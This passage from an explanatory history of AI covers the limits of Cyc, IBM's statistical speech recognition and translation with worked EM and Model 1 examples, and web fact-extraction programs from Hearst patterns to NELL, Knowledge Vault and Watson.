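The sizes are in different units, since a frame is a record for one concept and holds several assertions. In the mid-1990s Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions. At ten assertions per concept, 30 million assertions correspond to about three million frames. Cyc therefore probably grew well past the size that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought sufficient, though it took ten times the labour they had estimated. The cost was only four times their estimate because they had budgeted $250,000 per person-year and the actual figure was about $100,000.

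So the project probably ran long enough to test the idea. Lenat also kept changing his target. In the early 1990s he expected reading to overtake hand-coding at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995. By 2001 he hoped for 100 million assertions by 2007. Liu finds that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

Outsiders had few chances to check what Cyc could do. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned it in a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that it "knows that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities" but not that people die without food. According to a mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Pratt had brought a list of questions and barely got to use it. The post estimated that Cyc had since tripled to 1.4 million assertions and doubted that this would have changed the result. One brief session with a program of under half a million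 assertions is weak evidence about the finished one, but it does show a practical problem with hand-coding knowledge, which is that coders most easily overlook the facts everybody takes for granted.

By 2016, Lenat considered Cyc largely done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project by Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc, to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was supposed to give its reasons for each patient it chose. Developers first had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface for doctors. Cycorp, which took over the project from MCC, advertises uses in healthcare, finance and energy in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021). It contrasts Cyc with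 machine learning, which it says needs a lot of data and cannot explain its results.

These jobs are useful, but they resemble what expert systems already did, with specialists adding knowledge for each new task. Cyc did not become the machine that Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years, though Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to rule out unpublished successes.

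### What Cyc's failure refutes

Cyc's failure is weak evidence against the claim that knowledge matters, because a program can have tens of millions of facts and still lack something else it needs. In *Logic, Math and AI* (2023), Stephen Wolfram agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode it as a separate question.

The stronger claim, that intelligence needs no new method of reasoning, seems less plausible. If knowledge were enough, Cyc should not have needed a thousand special modules to stay usable as its knowledge grew. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods of reasoning as a kind of knowledge, so Lenat could have replied that the modules were knowledge too. But if everything that makes a program work counts as knowledge, no experiment could show that something else was missing.

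The choice of logic is a more likely cause. A sentence must be given one exact meaning before it can be stored in CycL, and ordinary sentences are full of metaphor and ambiguity. Lenat and Feigenbaum found eight metaphors in the opening sentences of a single news story about a lawsuit. Cyc was supposed to learn how to interpret such sentences, so the choice of logic probably limited how much it could learn from reading. But Cyc is only one project, and it combined logic with hand-coding, so it is impossible to tell from its failure alone which of the two was responsible.

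Cyc is good evidence against one part of the claim about a hand-written seed, that a large enough seed will let a program learn rapidly by reading, at least for a seed of Cyc's size written in logic. With the yield of 0.2 in the illustration, 30 million items would bring in another six million a year without anyone typing them in, and nothing like that happened. The published figures do suggest that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Some of that drop may be the acceleration Lenat hoped for, but Cycorp was by then working mainly for commercial clients, and rules that a business has already written down are easier to enter than common sense.

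The other part of the claim is that a machine cannot learn to read without such a seed. Cyc's failure does not disprove this, because someone who believed it in 1987 could conclude that the seed should have been larger or better. The economist Robin Hanson later drew on Cyc in the debate over an intelligence explosion. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he was still arguing, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that Cyc held lessons for developers of language models. To refute the claim, somebody would have to build a machine that became good at language without people first writing down what it needed to know.

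## Speech recognition and machine translation turn to statistics, 1971 to 2009

While Lenat was arguing for a hand-written seed of knowledge, researchers at IBM were training speech recognition and machine translation programs on recordings and translations, with almost no hand-written knowledge of language. Other groups had approached both problems with hand-written rules.

### The hand-built systems

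In 1971 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a five-year programme on understanding connected speech. Its goals included a vocabulary of 1,000 words, many speakers and errors of meaning in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes one of the systems that Carnegie Mellon University built for the programme. Hearsay-II was a set of programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as how sounds make up syllables or which words can follow each other. The programs recorded their guesses in a shared store, the blackboard, where other programs could use them. If the sound might be "tell" or "till", and then "brings" or "rings", there were four possible phrases, and the system's knowledge of grammar might rule some out. Hearsay-II interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly.

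Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, got about 95 per cent right with a simpler design. Its builders combined all the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one large network, which Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound. Part of this design came from Dragon, an earlier program by James Baker, a Carnegie Mellon student who treated speech as a problem in probability and later joined IBM. Harpy was brittle in much the same way as an expert system, because it had no path for a sentence its builders had not included.

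Rule-based translation had already suffered a setback. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding largely stopped. SYSTRAN, a Russian-English program by the Hungarian-born Peter Toma, survived on German research money until the US Air Force installed it in 1969. The European Commission later adopted it. In *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, Pigott (1993), a translator who joined the Commission's project in its first weeks, recalls that SYSTRAN translated "on the other hand" as *sur l'autre main*, which refers to a literal hand. The fix was to add the idiom to the dictionary, and he could already imagine needing hundreds of thousands of such entries.

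Coding the grammar was just as laborious. More than 40 per cent of the words in a typical English sentence can be more than one part of speech. For example, "light" can be a noun, a verb or an adjective. Some of these distinctions, such as past tense against past participle, took several thousand lines of code. After 17 years the Commission had 16 of the 72 possible language pairs among its nine official languages. Closely related languages could share existing parts, so Pigott expected French-Portuguese to need only two person-years. But he estimated that the analysis of Danish, Dutch or Greek would take seven or eight person-years each. The translations into German were still mostly unsatisfactory after ten years.

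Grammar books were of limited help to SYSTRAN's developers. The books describe the colon mainly as a mark inside a sentence, but in the texts SYSTRAN translated, the colon usually ended one. When the developers changed the program's default to match, the translations improved considerably. A computer could have found how often colons ended sentences by counting.

### The most probable sentence

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which began work on speech in 1972, built its whole method on counting. It borrowed the idea of a noisy channel from the theory of telecommunications. The speaker has a sentence *W* in mind, the channel turns it into a sound *A*, and the program has to work out which *W* most probably went in. By Bayes' theorem,

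P(*W*|*A*) = P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*) / P(*A*).

The sound is the same for every sentence the program considers, so P(*A*) does not affect the choice, and the program picks the *W* that maximises P(*A*|*W*)P(*W*). Suppose P(*A*|*W*) is 0.003 for "till Bob" and 0.002 for "tell Bob", but people say "tell Bob" ten times as often. The product for "tell Bob" is then almost seven times as large, so the program picks it. IBM's program made such choices using two sets of probabilities, where Hearsay-II needed a rule.

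P(*W*) comes from a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is without using the audio. IBM mostly used trigrams, sequences of three words. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from the two before it, so the probability of "home" after "went straight" is the count of "went straight home" in a body of text divided by the count of "went straight". Multiplying these probabilities along the sentence gives P(*W*). An n-gram model does the same with sequences of *n* words.

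Most possible trigrams never appear in the training text. A vocabulary of 42,000 words allows 74 trillion of them. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that IBM's training text for translation contained about 75 million different trigrams, 71 per cent of which occurred only once. Trigram counts alone would give a good sentence a probability of zero if it contained one new trigram. IBM therefore mixed the trigram estimate with estimates from word pairs and single words, which are less precise but rarely zero.

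P(*A*|*W*) comes from a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of states, each corresponding to a sound or part of one. The program divides a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second. From one slice to the next, the model has a certain probability of staying in the same state and a certain probability of moving on. Each state also has its own probabilities of producing different acoustic measurements. The states are hidden because the recording contains only the measurements. To find P(*A*|*W*), the program adds up the probabilities of all the ways the chain could have produced the sound.

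To train the model, the program starts with rough probabilities and improves them. In a three-slice recording of somebody saying "no", for example, the "n" might last for one slice or two. If the current probabilities make two slices three times as likely as one, the program counts the middle slice as three quarters "n" and one quarter "o". It does this for all the recordings, recalculates the probabilities from the fractional counts and repeats the process. After each round, the new probabilities fit the recordings at least as well as the old ones. This procedure is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

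People had to supply a transcript of each recording and a list of the sounds in each word. They did not have to mark where each sound began, or explain how they told an "n" from an "o", which hardly anyone could do. Recognising speech is a clear case of tacit knowledge, and IBM had found a way to get that knowledge into a machine without interviewing people about how they do it.

By the mid-1980s IBM had a dictation system with a 20,000-word vocabulary, though users had to pause between words. Lippmann (1997) reported that the largest vocabularies for continuous speech exceeded 65,000 words, but that commercial recognisers had succeeded in only a few restricted uses. Machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people did.

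### Learning to translate from parliamentary debates

In the late 1980s the IBM group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. The program treated the French as if its writer had started from an English sentence, and searched for the most probable one. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, published by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues in 1993, explains why the group modeled translation from English to French when the task was to translate French into English. The translation model was poor at telling a well-formed sentence from a jumble. In this direction, it only had to check that the English contained words that would account for the French, while the language model handled the English grammar.

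The simplest of their five translation models, Model 1, assumes that each French word comes from one word in the matching English sentence, and that every word in that sentence is equally likely to be the source. Its main parameters are probabilities such as *t*(maison|house), the chance that "house" produces "maison", which the program has to learn without being told which words correspond.

Suppose the training data has only two pairs of sentences, "la maison / the house" and "la fleur / the flower", and all three French words start out equally probable for each English word. (This example omits the empty English word that IBM's version includes to account for French words with no obvious source.) In the first round, "la" in the first pair could equally well come from "the" or "house", so each gets half a count for it. The same goes for "maison" and for both French words in the second pair.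 Over both pairs, "the" gets one count for "la", a half for "maison" and a half for "fleur". Dividing by the total of two gives *t*(la|the) = 0.5. "House" has a half each for "la" and "maison", so *t*(maison|house) is also 0.5.

In the second round, "the" and "house" are still equally likely to produce "la", so each gets half the count for it. "House" now produces "maison" with probability 0.5 and "the" with probability 0.25, so "house" gets two thirds of the count for "maison" and "the" gets one third. "The" has a total count of 1 for "la" and a third for each of the other two words, so *t*(la|the) = 1 ÷ (5/3) = 0.6. "House" has a half for "la" and two thirds for "maison", so *t*(maison|house) = (2/3) ÷ (7/6) ≈ 0.57.

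| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "house" produces "maison" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "house" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

With further rounds, the first two probabilities approach 1. "La" and "the" appear in both pairs, and once "the" accounts for "la", "house" is left to account for "maison". Model 1 reaches the same answer from any starting probabilities, as long as none of them is zero.

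The group's 1990 paper used 40,000 sentence pairs and the 9,000 most common words of each language. By 1993 the group had 1,778,620 pairs from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which publishes them in English and French. The program began with 2.4 billion probabilities, all equal. It ran 12 rounds of training, starting with Model 1 and moving to models that also handled word order and English words that yield several French ones. About 1.7 million probabilities then remained above the cut-off, an average of 39 French words for each English word. Some were odd, such as the 0.42 probability that "farmers" produced "les", close to the 0.44 for "agriculteurs", because French often has an article where English has none.

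This is evidence against the premise that a machine with little knowledge must learn slowly. The program started with no information about which words corresponded and found millions of plausible links within a dozen passes. But Lenat and Feigenbaum were thinking of a reader who understands the text. Model 1 gives "pen" the same translation probabilities in "the ink is in the pen" and "the box is in the pen", although the word means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

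The method also required much less of its builders than SYSTRAN did. In *A Statistical MT Tutorial Workbook*, Knight (1999) promised readers that after a day's work they would know almost as much about statistical translation as anybody did.

### Candide against SYSTRAN

ARPA (now DARPA) tested IBM's translation program, Candide, against SYSTRAN. Judges scored each sentence for fluency in English, regardless of accuracy. To score adequacy, they compared the output with an expert translation, fragment by fragment, and marked how much of the meaning it conveyed. They also answered comprehension questions about the articles. White and O'Connell (1994) give the scores out of 1 in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*.

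| | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN, 1992 | 0.466 | 0.686 | |
| Candide, 1992 | 0.511 | 0.575 | |
| SYSTRAN, 1993 | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| Candide, 1993 | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |

Candide's translations were in better English but conveyed less of the French meaning. This fits its design, because the language model gives natural-sounding sentences higher scores whether or not they are correct translations. The test material may also have put Candide at a disadvantage, because IBM had trained it mostly on parliamentary debates and the tests used news stories and articles about company mergers.

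ARPA invited more commercial systems to the next round, in January 1994. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that one of them, XLT, came first among the French-English systems on all three measures. Candide trailed it narrowly in fluency (0.524 to 0.554) and by much more in adequacy (0.638 to 0.786). SYSTRAN came last in comprehension with 0.684, although it had beaten Candide comfortably the year before. Such a large swing on a set of 20 articles suggests the rankings were not very reliable.

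Statistics had not beaten rules by 1994, but in about five years Candide had come close to a program developed over more than two decades. Candide wasn't purely statistical, since Berger and colleagues describe hand-written steps that replaced verb forms with infinitives and moved words around. "My aunt's pen" became something like "pen 's my aunt", to match *le stylo de ma tante*. Without such steps, the program would have had to learn that "speaks" goes with "parle" and "speak" with "parlent" as two unrelated facts.

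### More text against better methods

Robert Mercer, a colleague of Jelinek's, coined the slogan "There is no data like more data" in 1985, according to kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested the idea in 2001 by training four kinds of learning program on a simple task, choosing between commonly confused words such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, while most researchers on such problems used a million or less. All four programs kept improving up to a billion words, and the worst program at that size did better than the best at a million. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their effort between improving algorithms and building larger collections of text.

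The task suited the argument because any published text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label a billion words. Manual entry no longer limited progress, but accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the amount of text grew tenfold, so each improvement needed far more text than the last.

In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built much larger language models, training them on up to two trillion words of text and storing up to 300 billion n-grams. They also tried a crude method for handling unseen sequences, which they called Stupid Backoff. If a five-word sequence had never occurred, the program used the score for its last four words multiplied by 0.4, and repeated this step with shorter sequences as needed. The resulting scores are not proper probabilities. With little text, this method did worse than the best smoothing method of the time, but the difference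 almost disappeared as the amount of text grew. The translations also kept improving, although each doubling of general web text helped less than a doubling of news text had. In the same year, Google replaced SYSTRAN, which had supplied most of its online translations, with its own statistical system.

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also of Google, drew the general lesson in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded before many easier language tasks because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, so huge numbers of examples already existed. Hardly anyone marks the grammatical structure of sentences except to train a machine. The three advised researchers to choose problems where the data already existed, and to prefer simple models with a lot of data to elaborate ones with less.

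This seriously weakens the premise that knowledge enters a machine only when people write it down for the machine, because the Canadian translators were writing for members of parliament. But the knowledge still came from people, and the argument has little bearing on tasks that leave no such record.

### What people still made by hand

For those tasks, researchers had to pay for the examples. The best-known collection is the Penn Treebank, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania produced between 1989 and 1992. It contains about 4.5 million words of American English, each labelled with its part of speech, and more than half of the text is also marked with the structure of each sentence. A program annotated the text first, and trained annotators corrected the results. Like knowledge engineering, this work took experts years, but they only had to judge particular sentences rather than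 state rules, and later learning programs could use those judgements in ways the experts had not planned.

Researchers also chose the features, the properties of the data that a program could take into account. Statistical methods then determined how much weight to give each one. A program that finds people's names might use features such as whether a word has a capital letter and whether "Mr" comes before it. If nobody thought of "Mr", the program could not learn that it mattered. Speech systems also depended on pronunciation dictionaries and on engineers' decisions about which measurements to take from the sound.

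### The linguists' objections

Jelinek is famous for saying that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. The best evidence for the remark is his own recollection, in which the linguist leaves rather than being fired: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin give this version in their 2009 textbook, and Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* repeats it. Wikiquote's main entry begins "Every time I fire a linguist", while Newmeyer, in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a 2010 message to fellow linguists, gives "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". The kube-dojo timeline dates the remark to a talk in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988. Jelinek later titled an article *Some of my best friends are linguists*, and Brown and colleagues wrote that they meant neither to ignore linguistics nor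 to replace it.

Noam Chomsky had raised the main objection to statistical models of language in 1957. Nobody had ever said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, so he argued that a statistical model would rate both as equally improbable. Yet any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. His argument holds for raw counts but not for models that estimate the probability of word sequences they haven't seen. In 2000 Pereira trained a model that grouped words into classes by the words that appeared near them, and it rated the first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

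Chomsky's point about distance was stronger. In "The keys to the cabinet by the door are missing", a trigram model chooses between "is" and "are" based only on "the door", and will probably get it wrong. A longer window helps, but a sentence can always be longer than the window. IBM more or less conceded this. Berger and colleagues say the trigram model "leaves much to be desired", and they added a grammar that could link distant words. Because the grammar was trainable, IBM was conceding a weakness of trigram models, not a need to write rules by hand.

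Chomsky has also complained that predicting text well does not explain how language works. Norvig replied in 2011 that scientists can learn something from a good statistical model, and that speakers' judgements of what is grammatical are often a matter of degree. This disagreement is about the purpose of linguistics, and engineers don't need to settle it to build a working translator. They have more reason to worry that a child learns a first language from perhaps 100 million words or fewer, about a twenty-thousandth of what Google used in 2007. Something makes up the difference, whether it is inborn grammar, a better way of learning, or the sights and actions that come with the words.

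### Speech and translation since then

For widely used languages, learning from data has largely prevailed over hand-coded rules. Neural networks that learn to predict the next word have replaced n-grams, and by 2025 general-purpose language models were among the best translators in international evaluations. Speech recognisers now transcribe clear English about as accurately as professional typists, though noise, strong accents and several people talking at once still cause errors.

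Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no large collection of translated text like the Canadian parliament's proceedings. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a family of speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. Meta reported that the recognisers got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of those 1,600 languages. To cover the rarer ones, it had paid local speakers to make recordings and transcribe them, so the supply of hand-made transcripts still limits speech recognition in these languages.

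Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same grammar book, word list and example sentences. In a 2025 paper, Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested the book's explanations of grammar separately from its translated examples and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A linguist, Eline Visser, had gone to the Kalamang speakers to collect them.

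## Programs that gathered facts from the web, 1992 to 2018

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that a program would need a lot of common sense knowledge before it could learn much by reading. Starting in 1992, other researchers wrote programs that collected facts from text with almost no such knowledge. The programs searched for a few useful phrases and ignored the rest of the text.

### Patterns and bootstrapping

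*Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) starts from an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang". A reader who has never heard of a Bambara ndang, and has only a vague idea of what a bow lute is, can still tell that the ndang is a kind of bow lute. A program can reach the same conclusion using the rule that in "X such as Y", Y is a kind of X. Hearst's other patterns included "Y and other X" and "X, including Y". The program has to find where each noun phrase begins and ends, but it does not have to interpret the phrase.

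Hearst tried the "such as" pattern on 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia. The phrase occurred in 7,067 sentences, but she accepted only nouns without modifiers, which left 152 relations. In 106 of these, both words were already in WordNet, a hand-built thesaurus, but WordNet lacked the link between them in 45 cases. Most of the relations looked right, though one classed a king as a kind of institution. About 20 million words of newspaper text yielded only 46 relations.

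Simple patterns were still competitive in 2018, when Nickel, Kiela and Roller reported in *Hearst Patterns Revisited* that, on standard tests of "kind of" relations, the patterns consistently beat methods that compare the contexts in which words appear. Hearst had less success using patterns to find part-whole relations, because the phrases that express them also express other relations.

Hearst also sketched a way to find new patterns. A system starts with a known pair, such as England and country, finds sentences that mention both, and looks for wording that the sentences share. That wording is a new pattern, which can be used to find new pairs, and those pairs lead to more patterns. This is a form of bootstrapping, in which a system uses the facts it already has to acquire more. Hearst worked through the steps by hand but did not automate them, mainly because she had no precise rule for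 deciding what the sentences had in common.

In 1998, the year he co-founded Google, Sergey Brin automated a similar loop with a program called DIPRE. He gave it five books with their authors and a collection of 24 million web pages. He intervened once, to delete 242 titles that the program had listed with "Conclusion" as the author. After three rounds on parts of the collection, the program had a list of about 15,000 books. Brin checked 20 of them, and 19 were real books and one was an article.

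A mistake like that does more harm in a loop than in a single search, because wrong facts lead to wrong patterns. Agichtein and Gravano (2000) therefore designed Snowball, a program that collected the locations of company headquarters from newspapers, to score each pattern against the facts it had already stored. For example, the pattern "company, place" might match "Exxon, Irving", "Intel, Santa Clara" and "Microsoft, New York", the last from a sentence about a New York-based analyst. If Snowball has already stored Exxon in Irving, Intel in Santa Clara and Microsoft in Redmond, the pattern is right in two cases out of three and scores 0.67. If two independent patterns with that score produce the same new fact, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.11, so the fact scores 0.89. The method assumes that each company has only one headquarters and that the stored facts are right.

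*Unsupervised Named-Entity Extraction from the Web* (Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues, 2005) describes KnowItAll, a University of Washington program that did not need people to label passages of web pages as training examples. An earlier project, described in *Learning to Extract Symbolic Knowledge from the World Wide Web* (Craven, DiPasquo and colleagues, 1998), had needed them. KnowItAll built phrases like "cities such as" from general patterns similar to Hearst's and collected the names that followed. To check whether Yakima was a city, it looked for evidence outside its own store, using search-engine hit counts to see whether "Yakima" and words like "city" appeared together unusually often. In one four-day run on a single machine, it extracted 54,753 facts.

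Search engines limited how many queries a program could send, so large experiments took days or weeks. *KnowItNow* (Cafarella, Downey and colleagues, 2005) replaced the queries with its own index of 60 million pages and judged facts by how often they appeared. This cut the time to minutes, though it found fewer facts.

The more text a program reads, however, the more repetitions it has to require before it accepts a fact. In an example from Cafarella and colleagues, there are 2,000 possible right answers and 2,000 possible wrong ones, and 90 per cent of extractions are right. In 10,000 extractions, each right answer appears 4.5 times on average and each wrong one 0.5 times, so an answer that appears three times has a 93 per cent chance of being right. In 20,000 extractions, the averages double to nine and one, and an answer that appears three times is more likely to be a repeated mistake,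 with only about a 20 per cent chance of being right.

### Extracting facts without a list of relations

With all these programs, somebody had to choose which relations to extract, such as headquarters or authorship. In 2007 Michele Banko and colleagues at the University of Washington introduced open information extraction, which removes that step. Their program, TextRunner, took the relation from the sentence itself. From "Edison invented the phonograph" it would extract "Edison", "invented" and "the phonograph".

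To train TextRunner, the researchers ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, over a few thousand sentences. Simple rules then marked which word groups were probably good extractions. Parsing the whole web would have been too slow, so TextRunner learned to recognise similar groups from clues that were quicker to compute, such as parts of speech. From nine million web pages it produced 7.8 million well-formed, high-confidence extractions, of which the researchers estimated that about 80 per cent were correct. On ten relations that KnowItAll could also handle, the two programs found about the same number of correct facts, but 12 per cent of TextRunner's extractions were wrong, compared with 18 per cent of KnowItAll's.

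Many of TextRunner's mistakes involved the relation. Given "Faust made a deal with the devil", it might extract "Faust", "made" and "a deal", which omits whom the deal was with. Anthony Fader and colleagues, also at Washington, corrected many of these mistakes in 2011 with ReVerb. It required a relation to be a verb, or a verb followed by a preposition, possibly with other words between them, so it extracted "made a deal with". To exclude overly specific phrases, it also required the relation to occur with at least 20 different pairs of things in a collection of 500 million sentences.

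Fader's group tested both programs on 500 sentences from the web. More than 30 per cent of ReVerb's extractions were in the part of its ranking where at least 80 per cent were correct. TextRunner had almost none there. Banko's group had earlier found that 80 per cent of TextRunner's extractions were correct, but they had counted only those that TextRunner rated as probable and whose relation appeared in at least ten different sentences. Fader's group later released about 15 million ReVerb extractions from a collection of 500 million pages.

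Because these programs had no list of relations, they stored wording more than facts. They treated "was born in" and "is a native of" as two unrelated relations, so they could not use one to check the other.

### NELL

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010. It was the most complete attempt to build a program that would learn to read by reading. Each day it was meant to extract more facts from the web and get better at extracting them, which is close to what Lenat had wanted from the reading stage of his plan.

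*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of NELL. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities, birds and athletes, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL also had two billion sentences from the web and could search for more pages.

In NELL, four learners worked from the same store of facts. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X". Another searched the web for known members of a category, found lists and tables that contained them, and took the other entries. A third classified names by their form; a phrase ending in "peak", for instance, is probably a mountain. The fourth looked for rules among the facts already stored, such as that an athlete in the NBA almost certainly plays basketball.

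Constraints linked the learners so that progress on one category could prevent mistakes in another. Nothing could be both a city and an athlete, so every known city served as a counterexample for the learners of "athlete". A fact about who plays for whom had to name an athlete first and a team second.

In each cycle, the learners proposed new facts and gave each a probability. NELL accepted a fact if one learner gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several learners proposed it, provided it broke no constraint. The phrase learner scored a fact found by *c* phrases at 1 − 0.5^*c*, so a fact that only this learner proposed needed at least four phrases. All the learners then retrained on the enlarged store of facts. The procedure resembles the EM algorithm that IBM used for speech. Beyond supplying the starting material, people only spent a few minutes after every ten cycles approving or rejecting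 new rules, of which they approved 92 per cent.

After 67 days and 66 cycles, NELL had accepted 242,453 facts. Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74 per cent were correct, but accuracy had fallen steadily.

| Cycles | Facts accepted | Estimated precision | Correct facts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 80,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 55,000 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 43,000 |

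Each estimate is based on a sample of 100 facts, so the last one could be off by about ten points, but the decline is too large for sampling error to explain.

### Semantic drift

Part of the decline came from NELL running out of easy facts. The rest came from semantic drift, the loss of accuracy when a system learns from its own mistaken conclusions. NELL had correctly classified "cookies" as a baked good. Web pages often say that cookies are enabled in a browser, so the phrase learner adopted "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies". The learner that classified names by their form supported the proposal because the name ended in "cookies". Because two learners agreed, NELL accepted persistent cookies, a type of computer file, as a baked good.

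Such errors can build up quickly. Suppose a program learns only from the latest round of facts, and each new round is 90 per cent as accurate as the one before. If the starting examples are all correct, accuracy after five rounds is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

The next case adds an outside check that passes 95 per cent of true facts and catches 80 per cent of false ones. In the first round, 90 of every 100 proposed facts are true. The check passes 85.5 of those and 2 of the 10 false ones, so about 98 per cent of accepted facts are true. The table also includes a weak check that also passes 95 per cent of true facts but catches only 20 per cent of false ones.

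| Accuracy after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| Weak check | 91% | 85% | 79% | 75% | 71% |
| Strong check | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

With the strong check, accuracy stays at about 97 per cent however many rounds follow. With the weak one it goes on falling towards about 41 per cent. NELL's learners were meant to check each other, but a check that shares the learner's mistakes, as with the cookies, is a weak one. (Language models trained on other models' output can decay in a similar way.)

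In practice, drift was much less even than in the calculation. Carlson and colleagues checked seven randomly chosen categories in more detail. In the last third of the run, six were at least 80 per cent accurate, and together they were about 94 per cent accurate. The seventh, card games, had filled with casino spam such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and none of the 25 entries they sampled was right. It was also growing fastest, and its 2,472 new entries lowered the overall accuracy of the seven categories to about 58 per cent. NELL would have avoided most of these errors if it had been able to detect this one bad category and stop adding to it.

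### NELL's later years

The first version never withdrew a fact it had accepted. Later versions could, and they received more help from people. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Never-Ending Learning*, count 85,088 corrections over the first 802 cycles, an average of 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Nearly all of them pointed out false facts. Project members made most of the corrections in the first two years, and visitors to the project's website and its Twitter followers made most of the later ones. If each correction took half a minute, the total was about 700 hours, far less than the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc. That total excludes the researchers' work on the program, including the new kinds of learner they kept adding by hand.

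By July 2017, NELL had collected about 117 million candidate facts, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. To test whether its reading had improved, Mitchell and colleagues retrained 12 versions from different dates, had each extract facts for 31 categories and relations, and judged about 11,000 of the results by hand. Later versions generally did better. The test measured how well each version ranked its 1,000 best new guesses, so the scores cannot be compared with the 57 per cent figure from 2010. The results are good evidence that NELL learned to read better, but the corrections and the new learners also contributed to the improvement.

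NELL still made some errors. It came to classify phrases ending in "layer" as positions in sport, including "cloud layer". It also kept looking for new planets and countries after it had found the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the "layer" error to NELL learning from examples it had labelled itself, and the continued search for countries to its weak ability to monitor its own progress. They also raise the more general problem that such a program can detect whether its conclusions agree with one another, but not whether they are true.

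### Freebase, Knowledge Vault and Watson

Companies with more money combined automatic reading with facts supplied by people. In 2007 the company Metaweb opened Freebase to the public. Freebase was a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. Volunteers edited it, and Metaweb imported data from sources such as Wikipedia. Google bought Metaweb in 2010. By 2014 Freebase had more than 600 million facts about some 40 million things, but it lacked a place of birth for 71 per cent of the people in it.

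Google built the Knowledge Vault, which Xin Luna Dong and colleagues described in 2014, to fill such gaps with facts from the web. It extracted 1.6 billion candidate facts from text, tables and page layout, and gave 271 million of them a probability of at least 90 per cent. The system compared these candidates with Freebase to estimate how reliable each extractor was. If Freebase had a birthplace for someone and an extractor proposed a different one, the system counted the extractor as wrong.

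Freebase also helped judge new facts. The extractors gave a 14 per cent probability that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had studied at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. Freebase showed that he had been born and raised in Madison, which increased the probability to 61 per cent. Lenat was right that existing knowledge helps a program learn from text, at least in a case like this.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, mostly worked from text instead of a database of facts. It searched about 200 million pages for possible answers to each clue, scored them with many tests, and combined the scores using weights it had learned from thousands of old clues with known answers. According to its developers, looking up the answer directly in a database would have worked for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. The clues varied too much in wording and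 subject. Watson's best-known mistake was to answer "Toronto" in a category called "U.S. Cities". Its developers had found that category names were an unreliable guide to the type of answer, so Watson gave them little weight.

Freebase was accurate but had many gaps. Knowledge Vault filled some of them with less certain facts. Watson was far better at answering questions, but it did not accumulate knowledge by answering them. All three relied on human judgement about what was true, either from volunteers or from the writers of a quiz show.

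### Why reading did not accelerate

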